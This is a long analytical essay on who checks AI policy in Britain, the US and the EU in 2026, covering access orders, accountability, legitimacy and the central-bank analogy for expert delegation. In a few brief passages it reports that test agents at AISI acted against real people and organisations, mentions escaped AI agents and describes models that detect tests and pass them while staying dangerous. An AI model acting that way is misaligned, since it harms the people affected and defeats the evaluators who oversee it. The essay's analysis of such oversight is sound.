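
### The White House and access to new models

The most forceful check on an AI company in 2026 came from an elected president's administration. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and covered the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. This account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026).

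Officials cited a national security concern without saying what it was, and later described it as a narrow jailbreak. They negotiated privately with Anthropic for the next 18 days. Selected partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. By comparison, Italy's data-protection authority took ten days to act against ChatGPT, and its ban applied only in Italy.

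On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). The company said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". It received permission for a wider launch on 8 July.

Later that month CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were choosing which organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously drawn up their own lists of trusted partners. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the White House approved private companies' releases. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), the White House called participation voluntary. But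 OpenAI's main rival had just lost two products in an afternoon, so OpenAI had little reason to test whether a request was optional.

The administration had grounds for concern about models that could find flaws in important software. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, accepts that the administration's action over Mythos may have been legitimate. Its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* objects that the administration has published no standards and that no statute clearly authorises such control. It argues that, without rules on who counts as a trusted partner, officials could give a new model to one party's campaign before an election and withhold it from the other. Nobody has reported that happening, but outsiders might have no way to find out if it did.

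The five senators also worried that if a model can become unavailable without notice, foreign buyers may choose a Chinese one. They pointed out that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order. A single share price is weak evidence, but the broader worry is reasonable.

Congress has not managed to check any of this. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the commerce secretary for the legal basis, technical criteria and review process behind the decision (*AI policy newsletter*, 2026). In August the five senators asked how a company could appeal, and wanted an answer within 30 days. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 6 October two Democratic senators were still asking how far the industry had influenced the government's still-secret framework for frontier models. CAISI, the American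 safety institute, could not easily object either, because it is part of the department that issued the June order.

According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Byrne reminded Narayan on 8 July that Washington had recently delayed British access to some advanced models, and asked how Britain could reduce its dependence. Narayan talked about buying 100,000 AI chips, finding more suppliers and designing chips in Britain. None of these measures would give British researchers access to American models, and British voters have no say over an American president. Two months later AISI lost access to Anthropic's newest model, so the MPs had identified the right weakness early.

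### How the political system changes the answer

A British government with a large majority can usually win any vote in the Commons. Seven of the 11 members of the business committee are Labour MPs, and they backed a report asking for powers that Labour ministers had not sought. Yet almost every Labour MP who voted on copyright in 2025 voted with the government. Committee work lets backbenchers criticise ministers without defeating them, so ministers regularly lose votes only in the Lords.

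In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president can each block a federal law, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a determined minority. This makes it much easier to stop a proposal than to pass one. The Senate saved the state laws in one night, but Congress has since failed to agree on federal ones. The president can act alone, at least until a court or Congress stops him.

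The EU's AI Act shows elected bodies at their most productive. The European Commission drafts EU laws, but both the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must approve them. No government has a reliable majority in the Parliament. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and in 2023 members of the Parliament added duties for the large models behind chatbots like it. France, Germany and Italy wanted the developers to regulate themselves, but the final Act kept binding duties.

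The Act took three years to pass, and the Commission could not enforce the rules on those models until August 2026.

### The cases side by side

The table groups the main cases by who acted, with unelected bodies first. It is a selection, so the number of rows in each group does not show how much checking that kind of body does.

| Case | Who acted | Power | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright and the data bill, 2025 | House of Lords | Delay | Ministers published a report and an economic assessment; companies got no disclosure duty |
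| AI in weapons, 2023–24 | Lords committee | Advise | The ministry published its ethics panel's minutes but refused a definition |
| Language models, 2024 | Lords committee | Advise | Ministers did not adopt mandatory tests |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data-protection authority | Stop, then compel | New privacy controls within weeks; a court annulled the later fine |
| Clearview AI, 2022 | UK Information Commissioner | Compel | No final result; the appeal continues |
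| Grok's training data, 2024 | Irish regulator | Compel | X gave up the disputed processing in about a month |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2026 | Ofcom and other regulators | Compel | X restricted the tool, with ministers also pressing it |
| Rytr's review writer, 2024 | US Federal Trade Commission | Stop | Rytr withdrew it; new leaders cancelled the order a year later |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | Advise | OpenAI fixed two flaws within a business day |
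| AI that builds AI, November 2026 | AISI | Advise | The prime minister adopted its warning; companies got no new duties |
| Escaped AI agents, 2026 | European Commission, appointed with the elected Parliament's approval | Compel | Companies had to answer questions; no formal investigation by 4 December |
| AI and human rights, 2026 | Joint committee of MPs and peers | Advise | No published reply by the deadline |
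| Matt Clifford's two jobs, 2026 | Chair of a Commons committee | Advise | He resigned from ARIA in three days |
| Safety hearing, October 2026 | Commons committee | Advise | A critical report in five weeks; no new law |
| Questioning of the prime minister, November 2026 | Commons committee chairs | Advise | Public commitments that bind no company |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | US Senate | Stop | The ban fell and has not returned |
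| SB 53, 2025 | California's legislature and governor | Compel | Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | New York's legislature and governor | Compel | Similar duties from January 2027 |
| AI Act, 2024 | European Parliament and Council | Compel and stop | Binding rules, enforceable on general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US administration | Stop | Both models went offline worldwide; officials lifted the last limits after 18 days |
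| Early access to new models, July 2026 | White House | Stop | Officials reportedly chose the first users |
| Secret US framework, 2026 | Members of Congress | Advise | Still unpublished on 6 October |

Unelected bodies in Britain can fairly be called the main check for some jobs. Peers are the most likely to change a government bill against ministers' wishes. AISI is the only British public body that regularly finds out for itself what a new model can do, and regulators do nearly all the enforcement of existing law against AI companies. But unelected bodies are not the main check when it comes to questioning ministers. In autumn 2026, MPs did at least as much of that as peers and got quicker results.

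The claim that unelected expert bodies are the main check also fails where new rules are needed. Elected legislators made all the binding rules for frontier developers in the table, and they passed the laws that gave regulators their older powers. Unelected bodies are weaker still in the United States. The Senate, two state legislatures and the president account for most of what has changed there, and the FTC could not protect its own order once the president had replaced its leadership.

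Britain's experts are prominent partly because ministers have not delivered the AI bill they promised in 2024. If they had, AISI would probably have had a legal right to see new models by the time Washington asked companies to withhold them. That right might not have been enough to get the models, but only Parliament could have granted it.

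## Accountability: who can question and correct an unelected body

Voters do not elect the peers, regulators and researchers who check British AI policy, so someone else must be able to question them and correct their mistakes. Politicians usually promise this as "accountability", a term vague enough to cover almost any good quality in a public body.

### What accountability requires

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, proposes a narrower meaning of accountability, so that an observer can check whether an official is accountable. Under his definition, an actor owes an explanation to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

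The actor is an official or an organisation. The forum can be a person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office, and it need not be the actor's boss. The duty to explain may come from law, custom or the actor's own promise, but an actor who gives an account only when it suits has no such duty. The actor also has to justify what it did, so a press release about its achievements is not enough.

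Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some think a judgement is enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a penalty separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He counts fines and a forum's veto over a decision, and even the humiliation of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. A body other than the forum may impose the consequence. Auditors who find waste usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the head of the agency.

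Accountability in this sense differs from transparency. AISI could publish every test result it has and still answer to nobody, if no particular body had the job of reading the results and asking about them. Accountability also comes mostly after a decision, which distinguishes it from responsiveness, which means adapting to what people want, for instance by consulting them beforehand.

An independent body can be accountable, so it helps to distinguish accountability from control. Some writers treat control as part of accountability. A minister who tells an agency what to do controls it. Ofcom decides a case without a minister's instructions but may then have to defend the decision before a tribunal, so it is accountable for that decision without being under anyone's control.

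### A peer, a regulator and an institute director

Baroness Kidron had to explain her copyright amendments to other peers to win their votes, but nobody could make her justify them afterwards. The Commons rejected the amendments, but this did not affect her seat. The House of Lords regulates its members' personal conduct itself. A commissioner investigates complaints that a peer has broken the code of conduct, for example by hiding a paid interest, and the House can suspend or expel the offender. The commissioner does not consider whether a vote on AI was wise, so peers are hardly accountable for their judgement.

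Ofcom answers to a tribunal, MPs and ministers. A company that it fines can appeal to the tribunal, which can examine the decision and cancel it. MPs can question its chief executive about anything from staffing to the Grok investigation, but if dissatisfied they can only criticise her in public. Ministers cannot reverse a decision on a particular company, but they choose the board members and can decline to reappoint them.

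Companies can challenge a regulator more easily than the people it is meant to protect. A fined company has lawyers and a right of appeal. A woman whose photograph Grok altered, and who thinks Ofcom moved too slowly, can complain or seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. She would probably lose in court, because judges give regulators wide freedom to choose their cases. The Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly warned that gaps between regulators leave people harmed by AI without redress.

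Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, answers first to ministers and to the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. They can ask him anything, move him to another job or reorganise the institute. MPs can question him too, but by long-standing convention civil servants give evidence to committees on behalf of ministers and under their direction. When he appeared before the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October, the agenda put him on the same panel as Cat Little, the permanent secretary. If an MP had asked whether ministers had ignored a warning, he would have had to answer with his superior beside him.

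The move to the Cabinet Office also made it less clear which MPs should scrutinise AISI. The House appointed that committee to examine the business department, but AISI now belongs to another department. De Zoete appeared before the committee anyway, so the mismatch has done no visible harm, but it leaves AISI as a side interest for committees with many other responsibilities.

Much of the questioning goes through the minister, who can give vague answers. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan what rules required companies to report incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it. Later that month Narayan answered a separate letter about regulation from Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair. He confirmed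 that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject the week before, and enclosed an article he had written for The Times.

Committees sometimes learn of a decision only after it has been announced. Kyle (2025) wrote to the science committee's chair to explain AISI's change of name ten days after announcing it in Munich, and no law required him to ask the committee first.

### Which tools reach AISI

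Governments have built up other ways to hold public bodies to account, and they fit the three cases unevenly.

| | House of Lords and its members | Ofcom | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and tribunals | Cannot question what peers say or how they vote in Parliament | Firms can appeal; others can seek judicial review | Judicial review in principle, but advice binds nobody, so there is little to challenge |
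| Budget | The House sets its own | Mostly fees, under a cap from government | Parliament approves the department's total; ministers decide AISI's share |
| Audit | Covers the House's accounts | National Audit Office | National Audit Office, through the Cabinet Office |
| Appointment hearing | None | MPs question the chair-designate, but ministers can ignore their view | None |
| Freedom of information | Covers the House's administration | Yes, with exemptions | Yes, through the Cabinet Office, with exemptions |

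Audit, budget control and freedom of information law all apply to AISI, but only as part of its department. The institute's website describes it as a directorate, one of a department's internal divisions. Auditors could check whether AISI spent its money on the tests it promised, but they take policy as given and would not try to judge whether its researchers were right about a model.

Freedom of information law is a limited check on AISI. A journalist can ask for its report on a named model. The Cabinet Office can refuse if publication would endanger national security, damage the developer's commercial interests or break a confidence, and the journalist can then appeal to the Information Commissioner and a tribunal. But most of the sensitive material AISI holds came from companies in confidence or describes how to break into systems, so the exemptions cover nearly everything a sceptic would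 want to see.

The best available example of how the AI Security Institute (AISI) answers for a mistake is its accident of July 2026, when agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations. AISI published a report, contacted people affected, and notified GitHub, the code-sharing platform where the agents had caused trouble. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider giving the agents internet access. In his September statement to both Houses, Narayan wrote that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents, including AISI's, which was quite a severe judgement for a minister to make about his own institute.

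AISI chose most of the consequences itself. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, set three conditions for restarting them, concluded that it had met them, and resumed most of its testing about two months after the accident, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, but no outside body announced that it had approved the restart. A harsh penalty might have been a mistake, since it would have taught staff not to report the next accident. Letting AISI decide alone when it was safe to restart is harder to defend, because AISI would not accept a company's own judgment as proof of safety.

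### Participation, results and procedure

Accountability is one source of legitimacy, which a body has when the public has good reason to accept its authority. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy when people accept it because they or their elected representatives helped make it, and output legitimacy when they accept it because it solves their problem. A central bank relies mainly on output legitimacy.

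Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, objected that judging legitimacy by participation and results leaves out everything between the two. She added "throughput" legitimacy, which is judged by whether a body's work is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation with the people it affects. More participation may compensate for worse results, or the reverse. In Schmidt's view, good procedure cannot make up for a lack of both, while corrupt or biased procedure discredits both participation and results.

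The House of Lords has almost no claim to legitimacy from public participation, except that elected prime ministers appointed many of its members. It has some claim from results, such as the better-drafted law on intimate deepfakes. Its best claim comes from its procedures, because peers argue in public, vote on the record and publish the evidence their committees receive. That claim weakens whenever a peer with a job at an AI company speaks on AI, even if he has registered the job.

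Regulators get a little legitimacy from the elected parliament that gave them their powers. They consult before making rules, publish reasons and face appeals. Their results on AI are mixed, as the cancelled fine against OpenAI and the long dispute with Clearview show.

On paper, AISI has a stronger link to voters than Ofcom does, because an elected minister can direct it. Its procedures are partly open, since anyone can use its testing software, but it has no statutory duty to consult or publish. The main case for AISI is its results, which are hard to see. Nobody can count the attacks that a repaired safeguard prevented, and many of the findings that would support the case are confidential.

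### Findings that nobody outside can see

Suppose AISI's researchers discover, before a model's release, that it can disable a typical hospital's networks. They tell the developer, which adds a filter. The researchers judge the filter good enough and publish nothing. If no hospital suffers an attack in the next year, outsiders cannot tell whether the filter worked or nobody tried. If AISI had instead raised the alarm and the developer had delayed the release, outsiders would be equally unable to tell whether AISI had overreacted.

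Secrecy is reasonable here, but it is in tension with public accountability, as ministers recognized from the beginning. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, they promised "publicly accountable evaluations" and explained that only governments could run tests bearing on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

The few people who could judge AISI's decision all have some stake in it. The developer wants to sell the model. The minister may lack the expertise and will not want a public scare. AISI's researchers would be judging their own work. CAISI's staff would be the most competent judges if they had tested the same model, but they answer to the US government, not to British voters, and that government has its own companies to promote.

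AISI's openness about its July accident is encouraging but limited evidence. Some of the damage was on GitHub, where an outsider had already caught the malicious code and refused to approve it, so AISI could hardly have kept the accident quiet for long. There is no public case that shows how AISI behaves when it misjudges something that only its own staff and one company know about.

Delaying publication solves part of the problem. After OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, it described them publicly, and readers could see that the test had been worth doing. Discussing a repaired software flaw is mostly harmless, but some findings in biology may never be safe to publish, because a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous.

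The usual proposal for findings that cannot be published is to brief a few legislators in confidence. Britain already does this for its intelligence agencies through the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose nine members, drawn from both Houses, can see secret material from MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The law governing the committee does not name AISI, but it covers the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ and works with AISI. Byrne's request to read METR's unredacted report on Anthropic in confidence applies the same idea to a company.

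Such a committee would meet most of Bovens's conditions. Its members could call for the file on the hospital case, ask why AISI trusted the filter, and tell Parliament they were dissatisfied without saying why. But they would start from AISI's own account, and few MPs could spot a badly designed cyber test without their own technical staff.

Legislators briefed in confidence would also have to keep quiet about what they learned. Ron Wyden, a member of the US Senate's intelligence committee, knew that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2011 he warned that people would be "stunned" to learn how officials were interpreting the law, but he could not tell them what he meant. The public found out two years later, when a contractor leaked documents. Confidential briefing is better than nothing, mostly because officials who expect to be asked tend to keep proper records.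 But it can't reassure the public, who don't know what the legislators were told.

### Whom the public wants in charge

In British polls, support for regulation has grown as AI has spread. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that 72% of 3,513 UK adults said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022. NatCen ran the survey in November 2024 for the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies the social effects of data and AI. It drew the sample from a panel it recruits at random, which is more reliable than an open online poll.

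In the Ada Lovelace Institute's nationally representative polling, published in December 2025, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* adds that 84% were concerned about the government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when it regulates AI. Just over half (51%) did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. The results came out a day after the technology minister had in effect dismissed a general AI bill, according to Hersey (2025), *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*.

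The 89% figure may overstate public support. Respondents can easily agree that a regulator would be a good thing, and hardly anyone favours one without independence or powers. The think tank that paid for the poll also wants stronger regulation. A question that mentioned later access to new models, or higher fees, might well have produced a smaller majority.

Americans hold similar views. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult US citizens between 17 February and 20 March. It found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Only 17% expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade, and 42% expected it to be bad.

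Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys covering more than 30 countries, found that people in Southeast Asia had the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical. Together with the British and American figures, this suggests that many people want someone to have power over AI companies but doubt that their government will use it well.

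Consenting to a power is different from trusting the body that holds it. A voter might trust AISI's scientists completely and still not want them to have the authority to ban a model. Another might think little of Ofcom and still want it to fine X. The 89% figure is evidence of consent to a kind of body that Britain doesn't have, and it would be wrong to quote it as public confidence in AISI.

Trust in regulators seems to go with attitudes to AI. The Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos surveyed 3,727 UK adults. Helen Margetts, who worked on the resulting report, said that enthusiasm for AI was "strongly related" to trust in public institutions to manage and regulate it, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. This is a correlation, and the same survey linked optimism to regular use, which was more common among younger, richer and male respondents. Good regulators may make people keener on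 AI, but it is just as likely that contented people trust both AI and its regulators.

### The objection that elections barely work here either

Defenders of expert bodies can reply that elections are a poor way to hold anyone to account over AI. A voter has one vote every few years, and it has to cover the health service, taxes, immigration and everything else. Very few people will change their vote because Labour has not introduced its promised AI bill. The American figures show that majorities of both parties' supporters want more regulation, so wanting it gives a voter little reason to choose one party over the other.

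The objection is right about direct effects, since probably no minister anywhere has lost a seat over AI policy. But politicians also act on what they expect voters to care about later. Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times, and this may be one reason he raised it before anyone asked. Voters can punish visible failures like November's cyber attack on the work and pensions department, but not a secret misjudgement at AISI or a slow loss of human control that nobody has noticed yet.

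Elections also give MPs the standing to hold the government to account between elections. MPs can question ministers, reject their bills and, in the last resort, bring down the government. Voters can't judge the government on the missing AI bill until the next general election, which must be held by August 2029, but Byrne wrote to Narayan about AI regulation in September 2026 and received a reply, though a limited one, within a week.

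## Arguments for and against relying on unelected experts

Voters have little direct control over AI policy, so some people would rather rely on experts to restrain it.

1. Good AI policy needs specialised knowledge and a long view.
2. Elected politicians lack one or both.
3. Some unelected bodies have both.
4. So those bodies should be the main check on AI policy.

Lord McFall, then Lord Speaker, made a version of this case for the House of Lords in a 2023 PoliticsHome article, *The House of Lords is ideally placed to answer the challenges posed*. He wrote that peers feel less pressure than MPs from elections and the news cycle, that their committees look across several government departments at once, and that they include some of the country's "most eminent thinkers". He put AI at the top of the list of subjects they should think about.

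### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for part of AI policy. Only people who know how to attack a model's safeguards can find out whether they work. But expertise in machine learning does little to settle whether companies should pay a songwriter for training on her songs. Speed can also matter more than a long view. By early 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models could finish was doubling in under five months, so a body focused on the coming decades may miss important changes within the next few months.

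Someone involved in making policy must have expert knowledge, but politicians can get it from others. The political scientist Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, points out that elected politicians write very detailed tax policy, and that parliamentary committees and ministries hire consultants or keep experts on staff. MPs did much the same in October 2026, when they questioned former OpenAI researchers and within five weeks published a list of ten gaps in British AI safety policy.

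Short-sightedness is the more serious charge against politicians. Majone argues that politicians who expect to lose office sooner or later have little incentive to adopt policies that will succeed only after the next election. AI rules that prevent a disaster in 2031 win no votes in 2029, which may help explain why Britain's promised AI bill never appeared. But politicians sometimes plan ahead. British ministers founded AISI before any AI disaster had happened, and the European Parliament wrote duties for large models into the AI Act within months of ChatGPT's release.

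The third premise is the weakest, at least in Britain. Peers have the job security needed to take a long view, but few of them know how AI models work. AISI's researchers do know, but a prime minister can move their institute between departments without a vote. McFall partly conceded the peers' lack of expertise when, in the same article, he asked Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, to reconsider a cap of two independent peers a year so that the House could recruit more experts.

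The experts also disagree with one another. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent people might fail to control. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But many AI experts are not experts in AI risk, and only 21% of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off.

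The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm by concentrating power. AISI's directors took nearly the opposite view in their letter of November 2026. Progress in 2026 has been faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's account implied, but their worry about concentrated power looks more justified after a summer in which the White House reportedly chose the first users of new models. Because experts disagree this much, a minister who appoints them from only one camp largely determines the advice.

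*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments authorise private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits. The certifiers might have better technical staff than a regulator could afford, but they would depend on business from the firms they certify.

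Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because knowledgeable and patient people can advise decision-makers instead of making the decisions themselves. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that independent agencies need expertise but that expertise cannot justify them, since an expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to politicians. AISI already works roughly like this. Anyone who wants experts to have more power than AISI has must explain why advice is not enough.

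### Why politicians might tie their own hands

*Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (Majone, 1996) gives credible commitment as one reason democracies need "non-majoritarian institutions", public bodies that do not answer directly to voters. Politicians may sincerely want a policy today but know that they or their successors will be tempted to abandon it later, and a parliament cannot bind the next one. So they hand the decision to someone who will not face the same temptation.

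Majone's main example is a utility. Once a company has laid its pipes, ministers can please households by forcing prices too low for it to recover the cost of building the network. A company that expects this invests too little, or nothing.

The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose a minister announces that no model that fails a biological-weapons test will go on sale. A British developer's best model then narrowly fails, three weeks before a summit at which the minister hoped to announce the company's new headquarters. The minister would be strongly tempted to grant a waiver. Other developers know this, so they spend less on safety than they would if they believed the announcement. If the decision belonged to an official whom the minister could not overrule or dismiss, developers would have more reason to fix their models first.

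Developers might also benefit, because a company could plan better around a published test that officials applied the same way under every president than around sudden orders like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

One weakness of the argument for delegation is that it only binds politicians if they cannot easily take it back, and the US Federal Trade Commission's experience shows how quickly they sometimes can. Majone thinks overriding an agency should be neither too easy nor too hard, and offers German merger control as a model. When the Cartel Office blocks a merger, the companies can ask the economics minister to allow it, but the minister must first get the opinion of another independent body and then take the blame in public. Ministers rarely overrule the office.

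The other weakness, which matters more for AI, is that it makes sense for a government to bind itself only when it knows which rules it wants. A government that had fixed its AI safety rules in 2022 would have written them for models that could barely hold a conversation, and an official with protected tenure and a narrow statute might still be applying them.

Elections can also cause problems when politicians keep their promises. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), model officials who pander, choosing what voters want even when they know it is a mistake. In their model, unelected officials do best when voters know little about the right choice, information is hard to get, and results take a long time to show. AI safety meets all three conditions. But Maskin and Tirole also conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions,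 and that unelected officials should have less discretion than elected ones. Whether to release an AI model that might cause a catastrophe is both highly technical and extremely important, so their model supports arguments both for and against leaving that decision to unelected experts.

### What central banks show

Central banks are the usual example of successful delegation, and economists have studied them for decades. The argument for their independence is a version of Majone's. Nagel (2026), president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, explains it in the speech *Central bank independence*. A government promises low inflation, and workers and firms agree wages on that basis. The government can then boost output for a while by letting prices rise unexpectedly. But people learn to expect this and ask for higher wages in advance, so the country ends up with more inflation and no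 lasting gain in output. A central banker who does not need votes has less reason to create unexpected inflation.

Alesina and Summers's classic study, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), compared 16 developed countries from 1955 to 1988, scoring each central bank from 1 to 4 for independence. Countries with more independent banks had lower and steadier inflation, with about the same growth and unemployment. SUERF's *Central bank independence and inflation* (2023) calls the correlation between independence and inflation nearly perfect. In the 1970s, prices rose by an average of 4.9% a year in West Germany, whose central bank scored near the top, and 12.6% in Britain, whose bank did not.

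Later work has cast doubt on the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007) notes that Alesina and Summers relied on scatter diagrams and did not control for other possible causes of inflation. When the economist Jeffrey Fuhrer added such controls, the relationship disappeared. Adam Posen, another economist, suggested that countries where powerful groups oppose inflation get both low inflation and independent central banks, so the banks' legal status may not be what keeps inflation low.

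In the same American review, most of the effect seemed to come from rules that stopped central banks lending to their governments, while protecting the banks' governors from politics made very little difference. This is a point in favour of writing specific prohibitions into AI law, even if nobody creates an independent regulator.

Klomp and de Haan (2010) pooled the results of 59 studies in their meta-analysis, *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*. They found significant publication bias, meaning studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. After allowing for this bias, they still found that central bank independence had a genuine effect on inflation. But in a separate study of more than 100 countries, which Nagel cites, they found a significant effect in only a minority.

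More recent research by the ECB (2025), the euro area's central bank, covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. It found that reforms that made central banks more independent improved monetary discipline, but larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect. According to SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, the effect was strongest in democracies, where central banks have to account for their decisions in public. Central banks have an interest in such findings, so studies by outsiders deserve more weight. Still, the result suggests that independence and accountability can support each other.

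Legal independence alone does not achieve much. Nagel concludes that independence works when a central bank has legal protection, leaders who use it, and broad public support for stable prices. Inflation can also fall without greater independence. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* (2010), American inflation slowed sharply after the 1980s although the Federal Reserve had become no more independent. Independence has still spread. By one count, reported by the German research institute IMFS (2026), 35 reforms increased it after 2016 and only seven reduced it.

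On balance, independence probably helps to control inflation, but by less than the early studies implied. The ten-year delay weakens the case for copying the model for AI, as does a change of mind by one of its best-known supporters, Lawrence Summers. According to *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2018), a set of lecture slides on Tucker's book, Summers told him in 2017 that central bank independence might no longer be justified "in its current form". The problem by then was too little inflation, so the old temptation to allow too much had gone. If the case for insulating monetary policy from politics can go out of date in 25 years, the case for insulating AI policy could do so much faster.

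### Whether AI has an inflation target

A central bank's performance is unusually easy to check. A statistics office publishes inflation as a single number every month, and ordinary shoppers can understand a target such as 2%. A bank that keeps missing its target looks bad within a couple of years, and it can usually correct the mistake by changing interest rates.

AI oversight has several candidates for such a number, and all of them have problems.

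| Possible target | Can outsiders measure it? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI incidents per year | Partly, if companies must report them | A quiet year may mean good luck or poor detection |
| Length of task a model can finish alone | Yes | Customers pay for this ability, and it is not a harm in itself |
| Computing power used in training | Mostly | It measures a model's size better than its danger |
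| Yearly probability of a catastrophe | No | This is the right quantity, but nobody can estimate it well |

Nuclear safety comes closest to using the last of these. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, British safety officials published figures for tolerable risk, including a maximum 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for a member of the public. Engineers can estimate the risk from a plant using decades of records of failing pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable records of AI models escaping human control.

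Bank supervision is a better comparison for AI oversight than setting interest rates is. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* explains why the Federal Reserve's work on financial stability is harder to check than its work on inflation. The law sets no standard for how rare financial crises should be, much of the information belongs to individual banks and must stay confidential, and officials do much of their work in closed meetings with foreign regulators. AISI has all three problems. Tucker calls this sort of supervision a "trust us" regime because the public cannot judge it until a bank fails.

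He proposes that politicians choose how resilient the system should be and that officials work towards that standard. An equivalent standard for AI would need to be much more precise than "keep AI safe". For example, Parliament could forbid the sale of any model that gives a beginner working instructions for a named class of pathogen after experts have spent 200 hours trying to break its safeguards. An outside team could check compliance, but the rule would cover only one danger, and a model that detects the test might pass it and still be dangerous.

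### Knowing better and having the right to decide

Some opponents of expert rule would object even if the experts were pursuing exactly the right goal. Robert Dahl, the American theorist of democracy, used the word "guardianship" for rule by the specially qualified, an idea that goes back to Plato. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he addressed the hardest case for a defender of democracy, in which few citizens understood nuclear strategy, a mistake could be irreversible, and a small number of officials made most of the decisions. Advanced AI raises nearly the same difficulty.

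Dahl argued in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that guardians would need technical knowledge, an understanding of which ends are worth pursuing, and the character to put those ends before their own interests. Scientific training provides at most the first. Big decisions also involve trading one risk against another, and nobody is an expert in how much danger other people should accept. Dahl accepted the use of experts as long as the public kept the right to refuse their advice, as a patient can refuse an operation that a surgeon recommends.

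By that standard, none of Britain's AI bodies is a guardian. MPs overturned every copyright clause that peers added, and ministers can ignore AISI. A licensing board would come much closer if no politician could reverse its decisions on new models.

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing what people should do does not give someone authority over them. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and that reasonable people will always dispute who the political experts are. A panel of the best-qualified AI researchers, for instance, would consist mostly of well-paid men, many of whom have worked for the developers. A nurse or an illustrator could reasonably suspect the panel of sharing blind spots that no exam would reveal.

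Estlund defends democracy partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, and he does not think that voting makes every decision acceptable. An elected government that ignored all evidence about AI would therefore weaken its own claim to be obeyed.

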